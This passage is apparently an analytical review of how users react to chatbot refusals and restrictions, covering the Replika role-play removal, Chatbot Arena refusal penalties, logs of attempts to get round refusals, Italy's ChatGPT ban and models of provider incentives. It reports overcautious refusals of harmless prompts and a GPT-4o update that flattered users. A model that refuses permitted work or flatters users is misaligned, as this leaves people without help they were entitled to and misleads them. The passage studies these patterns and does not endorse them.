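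A chatbot that refuses a question it could clearly answer resembles the music player with the chip still inside. On this evidence, users might resent the limit less if the provider had kept the dangerous material out of the model's training, although they would still get no answer. They might also resent it less if they knew that other chatbots refuse the same questions. However, Gershoff and colleagues studied companies that disable features to sell a better version at a higher price. A provider that restricts a model to prevent harm has a better justification, if its users believe it.

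Some of the real cases behind these experiments look more like reactance. Verizon disabled some Bluetooth functions on Motorola's V710 phone and eventually paid more than $10 million to settle a class action. One reviewer went beyond disapproval and tried to get the functions back for everyone by offering $3,000 to the first hacker to reverse the change.

Feeling confined to a product can also drive people away from it, even if it works well and loses no features. In *Freedom of Choice, Ease of Use, and the Formation of Interface Preferences* (2011), Kyle Murray and Gerald Häubl found that people who had been given no choice of interface were more willing to move to a competitor afterwards, which they attributed to reactance. Practice makes people quicker at using an interface, which should keep them loyal to it, but a company that locks its users in may lose some of that loyalty. For AI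 products, the finding suggests that a restriction could do more damage where users already feel stuck, for instance because their employer pays for only one chatbot.

### Replika

In early February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, a feature that many of its users had built a relationship around. Replika lets people design a chatbot character and talk to it as a friend, mentor or partner. The company said it had two million users, including 250,000 paying subscribers, according to the Reuters report *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). Subscribers could make the character their romantic partner for $69.99 a year, and many engaged in erotic role-play with it. After the change, the chatbots began to reject sexual advances with the line "Let's do something we're both comfortable with."

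Italy's data protection authority had just banned Replika, citing media reports that the app exposed children and emotionally fragile people to sexual content. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, denied that the ban or pressure from investors had prompted the change. She said she wanted to set safety and ethical standards and keep the romance at a level suitable for teenagers.

Users posted screenshots of the rebuffs on Reddit and Facebook and demanded the old version back. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who considered himself married to his Replika, Lily Rose, told Tong that she was "a shell of her former self". Another user, Andrew McCarroll, felt the company had "basically lobotomized" his Replika. Startup Daily quotes a forum moderator who listed anger, grief, anxiety and despair among users' feelings and directed them to support, including a suicide-prevention forum.

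Kuyda told Tong that the company had "never promised any adult content". Artem Rodichev, a former head of AI at Replika, disagreed and said the company had leaned into sexual role-play once it saw that this could bring in subscriptions. Kuyda disputed this, though she confirmed that Replika had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures. The dispute matters less for reactance than it might for a court, because three years of role-play would persuade most people that they had this freedom, whatever the company had promised.

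In late March 2023, less than two months after the removal, Kuyda announced that people who had joined before 1 February could return to the earlier version. The restriction stayed for newer users, who had never known the app without it. Worchel's cookie experiment would predict roughly this split in resistance, strongest among users who had lost the feature and weakest among those who never had it. Tong's report does not give the number of subscribers who cancelled in the meantime, so it is hard to tell whether lost revenue, sympathy or publicity changed Kuyda's mind.

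The protest had the marks of reactance: anger, hostility towards the company and a demand for the lost freedom. But much of what users said was about missing someone. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that the removal led users to feel that their companion was no longer the same individual. This feeling predicted how much they mourned and how much less they valued the "new" companion than the original. The team's further experiments supported this account.

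Users in a smaller study also described the change as trouble in a relationship. The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* reports on written answers from 29 people aged 16 to 72 who used Replika as a romantic partner. Some had gone through virtual weddings and pregnancies. They were describing existing attachments, and the group was too small to show how common such reactions were among two million users.

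*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) offers a theory of why a change of behaviour can feel like the loss of a person. In this theory, someone in a long relationship with an AI forms a picture of who it is from its voice, appearance, habits, opinions and their shared history. After an update, the user compares the changed system with that picture and gives some features far more weight than others. Lily Rose kept her name and her pink hair, but her way of responding to Butterworth had changed, and that mattered most to him. In Miami, keeping the familiar name on the box seems to have helped, presumably because nobody had a relationship with the detergent.

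A user who feels reactance mainly wants the freedom to engage in erotic role-play, so another app that allows it should leave them fairly content, but it should not satisfy a user who is grieving for a particular companion. Butterworth found a substitute of sorts in a woman he met on a forum for mourning users, and they role-played by text. He said this helped him cope, but he still described himself as grieving.

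Ru notes that the question of identity arises only for users who care which AI they are talking to. The woman who asked a chatbot about ovarian cancer probably does not, so she would not grieve if its rules changed. Grief is more likely to matter for companion apps and for general chatbots that people treat as friends, such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew.

### What each study measured

| Study | Had people had what they lacked? | What the researchers measured | Best explanation |
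|---|---|---|---|
| Mazis | Yes | Ratings of detergents and views on regulation | Reactance or loss |
| Fleischmann and colleagues | Yes, in a story | Predicted intention to keep using the program | Loss |
| Park and colleagues | Only as a starting point on paper | Number and price of options chosen | Loss aversion |
| Gershoff and colleagues | No | Perceived unfairness and preference between brands | Unfairness |
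| Murray and Häubl | They had lacked a choice, not a feature | Choice of interface after free or forced use | Reactance |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Yes | Mourning, and a sense that the companion had changed | Grief |

Murray and Häubl probably came closest to testing reactance, because they varied people's freedom to choose, but they didn't take a feature away. Mazis studied a real removal, but inferred reactance from women's opinions of their detergent. There is therefore much stronger evidence that people resent losing a feature than that reactance is the reason.

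### Launching strict or tightening later

A provider that already knows it will need a restriction should expect less anger if it includes the restriction at launch than if it adds it a year later. People who have never had a function cannot miss it, and they are less likely to believe they are entitled to it. Loss aversion, reactance and grief all support this prediction, so the cause of the anger matters less to the provider than the timing of the restriction.

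Launching with strict restrictions also has drawbacks. Users bring expectations from other chatbots, so someone who could ask about medication doses elsewhere may see a refusal as a lost freedom on her first day. The printer and music player experiments suggest that she may also think it unfair if she learns that the company is withholding a more capable version. A strict product may never attract some customers who would have tolerated a later restriction, and because they do not complain, the provider may not notice that it has lost them.

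A provider that starts with strict restrictions can loosen them later, and the novices' reaction to Tom's late spelling checker suggests that many users would welcome that. The experts' reaction suggests that some would ask why the provider had not allowed the function before. If the provider had tested it in the meantime and found it safe, it could give them a truthful answer, which the experts thought the vendor of xText could not do.

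Providers often have to remove a feature after release because they learn of a danger only once people are using the product. Replika eventually exempted existing users, which spared those who would feel the loss most. An exemption works badly for a safety restriction, since the exempted users can still come to harm or cause it, and new users may resent the privilege. The experience of the Miami women who kept their brand suggests blocking only the dangerous function and leaving the rest of the product unchanged. That would have been harder for Replika, because for some users the function it removed was a large part of who their companion was.

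## How users judge AI refusals and what they do next

Much of the evidence on how users judge refusals comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two AI models and either pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch left out conversations with more than one prompt because users might have reworded a request in them or tried to get round a refusal.

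### The refusal penalty

Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of responses it had not seen before. It separated ethical refusals, which rest on law, morality or safety, from technical refusals, in which the model lacks the information or ability to help. A model refuses on ethical grounds if it replies "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" to someone asking how to hack a computer, and on technical grounds if it tells someone asking for the current gold price that it has no live data. The classifier also identified disclaimers, in which the model mentions a concern or limitation but still tries to answer.

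| Type of response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Many comparisons end in a tie, so the baseline for a refusal's win rate is 36%, the rate for normal responses, rather than 50%. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, and only 4% when the other model gave a normal response.

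Pasch calls this drop in preference the refusal penalty. An ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after controlling for the models and for the length and relevance of their responses. Disclaimers reduced it by 7 to 10 points, so users seem to mind a warning much less than a refusal.

### Sensitive prompts and longer refusals

Pasch then checked whether users accept a refusal more readily when the request is plainly harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects content such as hate speech and violence, flagged only 30% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. The other 70% included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of comparisons and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. The win rate was 15% to 17% for prompts about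 illegal activity or hate, but only 5% for sexual or violent ones.

Pasch concludes that users tolerate a refusal better when they can see a good reason for it. Reactance theory would predict this too, since fewer people believe they are free to get help with a crime than to hear a joke. But refusals of plainly harmful prompts may also do better because the other model in the comparison is more likely to refuse as well, and a refusal does better against another refusal than against an answer. About half of the comparisons involving illegal activity ended in a tie, as we would expect if both models often refused. The win rates for flagged and unflagged prompts do not adjust for the other model's response.

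Increasing the length of an ethical refusal by one standard deviation raised its win rate by 9 percentage points. The same increase in how closely the refusal matched the topic of the prompt raised it by 1.6 points. For technical refusals, matching the topic more closely raised the win rate by 2.5 points, but length made no clear difference.

Arena users favour longer responses of every kind, by about 8 points per standard deviation, so most of the 9 points for longer refusals may reflect this general preference rather than a wish for providers to take more trouble over refusals. Longer refusals may also be more useful. Pasch counts a response as a refusal even if it suggests a legal alternative, so some of the longer refusals gave users part of what they needed.

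### Does reactance explain the gap?

A technical refusal implies that the model cannot help, while an ethical refusal implies that somebody has decided the user should not have the answer, so only the ethical refusal threatens a freedom. If users minded only the missing answer, we would expect both kinds of refusal to do about equally badly. Taken at face value, Pasch's estimates suggest that the missing answer accounts for 21 of the 37 points and the reason for withholding it accounts for the other 16.

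The estimates can't be taken at face value because the prompts differ too much. If a model without live data gives a gold price, the price is probably made up, so a sensible user may prefer a response stating that the model lacks the data. But if one model refuses to tell a joke and another tells it, the second has done what the user asked. Technical refusals may therefore win more often because they are compared with worse answers.

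Pasch also did not measure reactance, which would have required asking voters whether they were angry or felt that the model had limited their choices. Pasch attributes the gap mainly to expectations and politeness: people treat a chatbot as a conversational partner, and an ethical refusal can sound like a judgement of their motives. A user who feels accused may be angry without feeling that the model has limited their choices.

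The setting makes it even harder to infer reactance. In the Arena, the other model's answer usually appears next to the refusal, so the user has what she wanted by the time she votes. The woman who asked about ovarian cancer would presumably vote for whichever model answered her, even if the refusal had not bothered her. Voting also has no consequences for the user, who could vote against every refusal she sees and still keep her subscription to the chatbot that refused. And the models date from 2024 or earlier, so their refusals may have been clumsier than those of current models.

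AI judges rate ethical refusals more favorably than users do. Developers often use one model to rate another's output, and Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena responses that users had judged. Ethical refusals won 31% of comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge and 27% with Llama, against 8% with users. The AI judges declared far fewer ties, which inflates the refusals' win rates, but the difference remains when we compare wins with losses. Ethical refusals had 0.16 wins for every loss with users, 0.46 with Llama and 0.62 with GPT-4o.

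| Judge | Effect of an ethical refusal on the win rate | Effect of a technical refusal on the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Users | −32 points | −20 points |
| GPT-4o | −12 points | −20 points |
| Llama 3 70B | −23 points | −29 points |

These estimates come from a slightly different calculation, so the figure for users is 32 points rather than 37. The AI judges marked ethical refusals down less than technical ones, which would be unexpected if the ethical refusals were just worse written. So users seem to object to something besides the quality of the text, and reactance is one possible explanation. But companies train models to decline harmful requests, and the same training may lead the models to rate such refusals too generously. Either way, a provider that tests its refusals only on AI judges will underestimate how much users dislike them.

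Newer evidence shows that the refusal penalty can be severe even when nothing is forbidden. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions with answers generated in advance by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some answers were correct, some were false, and none, two or four of the 18 were refusals, depending on the group. The refusals either stated only that the system was unable to answer or added that it had found too little or conflicting information.

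On a satisfaction scale of 1 to 5, participants gave unexplained refusals an average of about 1.2. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 in the groups that saw two refusals, but made no significant difference in the groups that saw four. An occasional refusal did not make the system seem more careful either, since participants rated its other answers no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

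The participants had not chosen the questions and probably did not need the answers, yet they still disliked the refusals. But the low scores are partly a result of the measure, because it is hard to be satisfied with "the AI's answer" when there isn't one. *Let Them Down Easy!*, an experiment with 480 people, also found that users preferred full answers to refusals, so the penalty for refusing is well established. The evidence for an extra penalty for ethical refusals comes mainly from Pasch's older data, because Nahar and colleagues tested only refusals attributed to a lack of knowledge.

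### What users do after a refusal

After a refusal, a user can accept it, reword the request, complain, try to trick the model into answering, or leave. Records of real conversations show how often some of these reactions occur.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs from two public research sites that offered free access to chatbots between 2023 and 2025. The analysis covers 15 models and includes only prompts with at least a slight sign of risk. Its main outcome is whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply.

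People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply, so a simple comparison of refused and answered prompts exaggerates the effect of refusing. With Koala, an early open model, users who were refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the difference shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts. The method works because chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt one time and answer it another. For example, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo opened with the same request for a story in which a Disney character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once.

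Kireyev obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest with the original GPT-4 of March 2023 (17 points) and smaller with the versions of November 2023 (13) and January 2024 (10). With GPT-4.1 mini, the newest model in the logs, it was close to zero. Users may have become used to refusals, or the refusals may have improved, but the people using each model also differed. Even for the same version of GPT-4o, the drop was 8 points in one sample of conversations and 3 in another.

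Short refusals by GPT-4 Turbo seemed to put off more people than long ones (17 points versus 10), which is consistent with Pasch's finding on length, although the margins of error overlap.

Kireyev also used an AI model to classify what people wrote when they continued after a refusal. Only 3,046 of the 22,242 refused conversations continued, and in 2,651 of those the next message contained text. The last column of the table applies the results to all refused conversations.

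| What the user did next | Share of next messages with text | Share of all refused conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sent nothing more | – | 86% |
| Repeated or reworded the request | 58% | 7% |
| Tried to get round the refusal | 20% | 2% |
| Changed the subject | 10% | 1% |
| Complained without trying again | 8% | 1% |
| Sent thanks, small talk or something else | 4% | 1% |
| Sent an empty message | – | 2% |

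The 86% is less of a mass departure than it looks, because many conversations on these sites end after one reply anyway. When GPT-4 Turbo answered a prompt, only about 36% to 41% of users sent another message. Some of what Kireyev measures as disengagement is also probably users trying again, since a user who pastes the same prompt into a new chat counts as having left the old one. This seems to have been common. In the three largest datasets with user information, both prompts came from the same internet address in around 80% of the matched pairs of near-identical prompts.

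After a refusal, 8% of users' next messages were complaints and 20% were attempts to get round the model's limits, compared with 1% and 6.5% after an answer. Both differences are consistent with reactance, but neither is good evidence for it, because someone who has already received an answer has little reason to complain or look for a way round the limits.

In one GPT-3.5 dataset, users appeared more likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Kireyev attributes this to a group of users who kept retrying, and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out that refusals had no effect.

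These shares can't be assumed to hold for a commercial product, because the sites attracted enthusiasts and people testing the models, and Kireyev deliberately included many risky prompts. It is also not always clear what counts as a refusal. The two AI systems that labelled the responses agreed on 89% of them, and replies that decline one thing but offer another are especially hard to label. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health conversations with chatbots, defines refusal more broadly, including replies that steer the user to a different topic. Someone who wanted to talk about her despair might well feel refused if the chatbot changed the subject, even if its reply is logged as an ordinary answer.

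### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, two months after it had banned Replika. The ChatGPT ban lasted until late April and offers a rare chance to see what people do when they suddenly lose an AI service.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked for signs that Italians were getting around Italy's ChatGPT ban. They used trends in other European Union countries to estimate what would have happened without the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point index on the first working day, and about 21 points higher over the whole working week. Use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9% for one type of connection but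 hardly changed for the more common type.

The index measures VPN searches relative to other searches in the same country and period, so the 52-point rise is not a percentage of Italy's population. The searches faded within days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, also reports that VPN searches rose and returned to normal after the ban ended.

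All these figures cover internet users in general, and some people who searched may have only been curious or never installed anything. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a later version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) call the evidence "tentative" and note that they had no daily data on actual VPN use.

The later version also withdraws a more dramatic result. In 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky had estimated that Italian software developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, and attributed this partly to time spent getting round it. With data on more than 36,000 developers instead of about 8,000, they found no significant change in overall output, and less experienced developers produced slightly more for a couple of days. *Beyond Code*, however, estimates that the productivity of users in Italy fell by 8.7%. Because it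 is unclear how much useful work Italians lost, it is hard to say whether lost use alone would explain the rush for VPNs.

The timing fits Laurin and colleagues' finding that people resist restrictions that do not look final. The authority had announced an investigation, not a permanent ban, and people shared instructions online for avoiding the block. But nobody asked Italians whether they felt the ban threatened their freedom, and a developer who needed ChatGPT for work had a practical reason to look for a VPN.

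A refusal is only partly like the ban. The ban blocked all use of ChatGPT, whereas a refusal blocks one request, so a refused user has less to regain and may not think it worth the effort. Users could get around the ban with a VPN, which is widely available, and then use ChatGPT as before. A VPN doesn't help with a refusal that comes from the model itself, so a user has to look for a workaround again with each refused request.

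The two cases also differ in who imposed the limit. Italians who evaded the ban were defying a government to remain OpenAI's customers, so any hostility they felt was more likely to be directed at the government. When a chatbot refuses a request, the provider imposes the limit, and the user can punish the provider by leaving. The rise in VPN searches is therefore evidence of how much people wanted ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how readily they abandon a product that restricts them.

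The ban could have shown whether users leave for rivals, because Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard had launched a few weeks earlier and, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky, remained accessible. But neither they nor *Beyond Code* tracked how many people switched, or how many of those returned to ChatGPT in May.

### Complaints and departures

A provider can easily count complaints, but the count is a poor guide to how many customers it will lose. In Kireyev's logs, users went on to complain in only about 1% of refused conversations, and they complained to the chatbot, not to the company. Probably even fewer people write to the company or post in public.

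Complaining can be a sign that a customer intends to stay. Replika's users protested because they wanted their companions back, and someone who has already moved to another app has less reason to protest. A user who gets three unhelpful refusals in a week may cancel without telling anyone why. App store ratings, including those of Google's Gemini, also don't show who left, since they record reviewers' opinions and not whether the reviewers stopped using the app.

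There is little evidence on whether refusals make users leave for good. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of the users who permanently abandoned it did so after one failed exchange, and 90% after three or fewer. This suggests that people can give up on a chatbot quickly. But the failures were exchanges that made no progress, not safety refusals, and the figures describe only the people who left. If most of the users who stayed also had a failed exchange or two, the failures would explain little about why the others left.

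To link complaints to departures, a provider would need to record, for each account, which requests the model refused, whether the user complained, and whether they were still active or paying some weeks later. It would also need a comparison group, because people who trigger filters may be more or less likely to leave for other reasons. Researchers could create one by applying Kireyev's method to accounts instead of single conversations, comparing users who happened to receive a refusal with users who sent almost the same prompt and received an answer.

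A randomised test would be more convincing. Kireyev objects that such a test means deliberately answering risky requests that the model would otherwise refuse. That objection is weaker for false positives. A provider could take requests that reviewers had judged harmless, let the filter block them for half of its users, and see which half cancelled more often.

Even this would not show why people left. A provider could ask a sample of refused users whether they felt the chatbot had tried to make a decision for them and whether they still needed the answer. If those who felt restricted left more often than those who only lacked an answer, reactance would be a more likely cause.

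Cancellations also don't show when users leave for only some purposes. The woman with the question about ovarian cancer might keep her subscription for work but take all her later health questions to a competitor. Her provider would see that she had stopped asking about health, but would need surveys or data from several companies to learn where she was taking those questions.

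## How user reactions change the provider's incentives

A user's reaction affects a restriction only if it reaches someone who can change the restriction or enters the data used to train the next model. Both happen, but the provider can rarely tell from the feedback whether the user felt reactance or was just unhappy not to get the answer.

### How reactions reach the provider

User reactions have their most direct effect through training. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had not intended to make ChatGPT more flattering, and believes that the update's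 changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Ratings could make refusals rarer in the same way if users give them a thumbs-down and no other signal rewards them. OpenAI does reward safe responses, and its account does not mention refusals, so this remains a guess. Ratings would not necessarily make refusals gentler either, since the reward models that score responses undervalue partial compliance, according to *Let Them Down Easy!*.

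OpenAI also tries each new version on a small number of users and records their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they use it. Some expert testers felt that the flattering version was slightly off, but the company launched it because the users in the test liked it, then withdrew it within days. It has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when these tests go well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

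Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank models by users' votes, so refusals lower a model's rank, though perhaps not by much. Ethical refusals made up about 2.7% of the responses in Pasch's data, and each reduced the chance of winning by 37 percentage points. A model with that refusal rate would therefore have raised its overall win rate by only about one point by never refusing. A model that refused 10% of prompts would have gained nearly four points.

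| Channel | What the provider sees | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings used in training | A thumbs-down on one response | Reactance and lost use, mixed together |
| Leaderboards | A vote for the other model's answer | Mainly lost use |
| Retention figures | A user who cancels or returns less often | Reactance and lost use, mixed together |
| App ratings | Stars, sometimes with a written complaint | Both, though the text may contain signs of reactance |
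| Press coverage | Angry quotations, some from people the restriction never affected | Reactance, vicarious reactance and a sense of unfairness |
| Enterprise contracts | A business that asks for fewer blocks or does not renew | Mainly lost use |

Enterprise contract decisions probably reflect little user reactance, because the manager who signs the contract is seldom the person whose question the chatbot refused. The manager instead sees the working time that employees lose. Press coverage overstates reactance because a furious user makes a better story than one who quietly found the answer elsewhere.

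### A simple model

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) divides the costs of a safety filter into the harmful content it lets through, the damage it does to the quality of answers, and its false positives and delays. A simple model of the provider's decision needs only the harmful content and the false positives. The provider chooses how strict to be so as to minimise this sum:

*(harmless requests blocked × exit rate × revenue per user) + (harmful requests let through × provider's own cost per request)*

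The exit rate is the share of blocked users who leave because of the block. Some leave because the product is now less useful to them, and others leave because of reactance. The provider's own cost is the part of the expected harm that it pays for through fines, settlements or lost business. This part may be small. As *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) points out, the public usually bears the cost of harms such as disinformation unless a court holds the company liable.

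Suppose a chatbot has 100 million sessions, each with a different user, and 1,000 of those sessions are harmful. The provider can choose between two filter settings. All the figures are invented.

| | Strict setting | Looser setting | Effect of loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 950 | 850 | 100 more get through |
| Harmless sessions blocked | 3% (about 3 million) | 1% (about 1 million) | 2 million fewer |
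| Users who leave (0.1% of those blocked) | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 fewer |
| Revenue lost ($100 per user) | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 saved |

Loosening the restrictions saves the provider $200,000 and lets through 100 more harmful requests, so it pays only if those requests cost the provider less than $2,000 each on average. If reactance doubles the number of users who leave, loosening saves $400,000, and the break-even cost rises to $4,000 per request.

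Suppose each harmful request does $50,000 of damage on average and the provider pays 5% of it, or $2,500. Without reactance, the provider keeps the strict setting, because $2,500 is more than $2,000. With reactance, it loosens the setting and makes a net gain of $150,000, while the extra requests do $5 million of damage, almost all of it to other people.

Loosening a filter can also benefit society. In this example, the strict setting blocks 20,000 more harmless sessions for each additional harmful request it catches. If each block wastes 25 cents' worth of a user's time and trouble, users lose $5,000 for each additional harmful request caught. The looser setting would then be better for society if a harmful request did only $3,000 of damage. A provider that loosens its filter under pressure from users may therefore be correcting one that was too strict.

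The result depends heavily on the exit rate, which nobody has measured for safety refusals. If the rate were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the break-even cost without reactance would be $200. The example also assumes that all users are worth the same to the provider, but those who leave may be worth more or less than average. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) studied two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Fewer people posted on the new sites, but they posted more per person, probably because those who moved had been more active from the start. If the chatbot users who leave are also the most active, the provider may lose its best customers or, on a flat subscription, the ones who cost the most to serve.

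Some people may also leave because they object to the restriction in principle, even though it never blocked them. Their number does not depend on how many sessions the filter blocks, so cutting the block rate from 3% to 1% may not win them back.

### Alternatives to loosening

Reactance makes a strict filter more expensive, but the provider can reduce that expense in ways other than loosening the filter. The next table keeps the same invented figures and assumes that reactance has doubled the exit rate to 0.2%. It also assumes that better wording removes all the reactance, that one in five wrongly blocked users verifies their identity to get an answer, and that nobody who means harm gets an answer this way.

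| Option | Harmless sessions blocked | Harmful requests let through | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict setting | 3 million | 50 | $600,000 |
| Strict setting with verified access | 2.4 million | 50 | $480,000 |
| Strict setting with better wording | 3 million | 50 | $300,000 |
| More accurate filter | 1 million | 50 | $200,000 |
| Looser setting | 1 million | 150 | $200,000 |

Better wording saves $300,000, compared with $400,000 for loosening the restrictions, and lets no more harmful requests through. Once the provider has improved the wording, loosening saves only another $200,000, and the break-even cost falls back to $2,000. In practice, better wording would save less. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals, but it also gives users part of an answer, and users with a better impression may still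 leave.

The more accurate filter saves as much as loosening does, so the provider should be willing to spend up to $400,000 on it. Some improvement may be cheap. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter that gives each request a probability score. The score determines whether the request goes through, and a second threshold determines which answers need a further check. Choosing all the thresholds together gave a slightly better balance between safety and over-refusal than fixed thresholds did, and sent fewer answers for the further check. But the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new requests.

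Verified access saves the least here because most people with a passing question will not go through an identity check to ask it. It suits professionals whose work regularly triggers the filter, each of whom may be worth far more than $100 to the provider.

### Competition

Competition raises the exit rate, because a user with a good alternative gives up little by leaving. If a more permissive rival raised the rate in the first example from 0.1% to 0.3%, the break-even cost would rise from $2,000 to $6,000. If every rival blocked the same requests, users would gain nothing by leaving, and the rate should fall.

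Economists have studied a similar choice on social media, where platforms decide how much unsafe content to remove. In Madio and Quinn (2024), *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, two identical platforms earn money only from advertisers. Each user joins one platform, while advertisers can use both. Advertisers dislike appearing near unsafe content, but users may enjoy it. When users find it easier to switch, the platforms moderate more strictly only if

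*φ < −λγ/2*

where φ is the benefit that users get from unsafe content (negative if they dislike it), λ is the damage it does to an advertiser's reputation, and γ is how much each advertisement annoys users. Competition therefore weakens moderation if users enjoy unsafe content, if they are indifferent to it, and even if they mildly dislike it. Mild dislike is not enough because stricter moderation attracts advertisers, and users dislike the extra advertisements. If advertisements annoyed nobody, the threshold would be zero and competition would push the platforms towards whatever users preferred.

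Chatbot users usually want answers to the requests that filters block, whether harmless or harmful, so under this model competition should favour looser filters for both kinds.

Users may also want things that are bad for them. Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, assume that harmful content keeps people on a platform for longer but makes them worse off, and that only some users consider the harm when choosing a platform. Competition eliminates harmful content if neither platform has an advantage and enough users take the harm into account. If too few do, making it easier for a rival to enter the market does not help users. They cite evidence that up to 60% of social media users have this kind of self-control problem. The model fits a companion app that a lonely user comes to depend on too heavily. It understates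 the risk from requests that endanger other people, because a user can understand that harm and still not care.

Social media platforms also have a reason to moderate that most chatbot providers lack, because one user's posts can drive others away. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) models how a few trolls whom everyone else finds intolerable can leave an unmoderated platform almost empty. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) similarly finds that removing extreme posts can attract moderate users and make them willing to pay more. But chatbot users do not normally see each other's conversations, so refusing to help one person build a weapon does not make the product more pleasant for anyone else. Models of social media therefore probably overestimate how strict a chatbot provider would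 choose to be.

In Liu and colleagues' single-platform model, a platform that charges subscriptions always gains from a more accurate filter, but one funded by advertising may not, because better filtering can shrink its audience. This result depends on users reading each other's posts, so it should not apply to chatbots. Revenue per user still matters, though. If a free user brings in $10 from advertising instead of $100, losing one costs the provider a tenth as much, and the break-even cost in the first example falls to $200.

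Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, is more optimistic about competition. Tsoy considers a provider that sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer chatbot. The firms pay when the chatbot causes trouble, for instance by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. A firm that reduces these accidents lowers its costs and takes sales from its rivals, so competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. If five firms sell moderately similar products (a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that cutting costs by a dollar is worth about 2.3 times as much to the firm as to the industry. The provider may still invest too little, because it bargains with each firm over fees and receives only part of the benefit of its investment.

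Tsoy assumes that investing in safety never makes an AI model less useful. This is reasonable for extra training data that helps the AI model tell good advice from bad, but it leaves out false positives, and therefore the users who resent filters. Tsoy's result therefore suggests that competition encourages more accurate filters, but not that it encourages stricter ones. Tsoy's analysis also excludes catastrophic risks.

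Research on races between developers covers those risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race or pause while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Faster safety research makes it easier for the firms to hold back, but they may still race even if that research moves almost as fast as they can. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind their opponent were more inclined to choose unsafe development. These studies concern how fast firms develop AI, not what a chatbot refuses. If the same pattern holds for refusals, a provider already losing users to a rival will be the most tempted to drop an unpopular restriction.

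Anthropic made a similar argument in the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. The company had previously committed to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". In making this argument, Anthropic discussed rivals' behavior and did not mention complaints from users.

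Competition can also help people whom one provider wrongly blocks. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that several AI providers can together serve a user as well as one that fully shares her aims, even if none of them does, provided some mixture of their aims comes close to hers. The woman who asked about ovarian cancer could ask another chatbot. But someone planning a poisoning could also try other chatbots, and needs only one that will answer.

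### What makes providers keep restrictions

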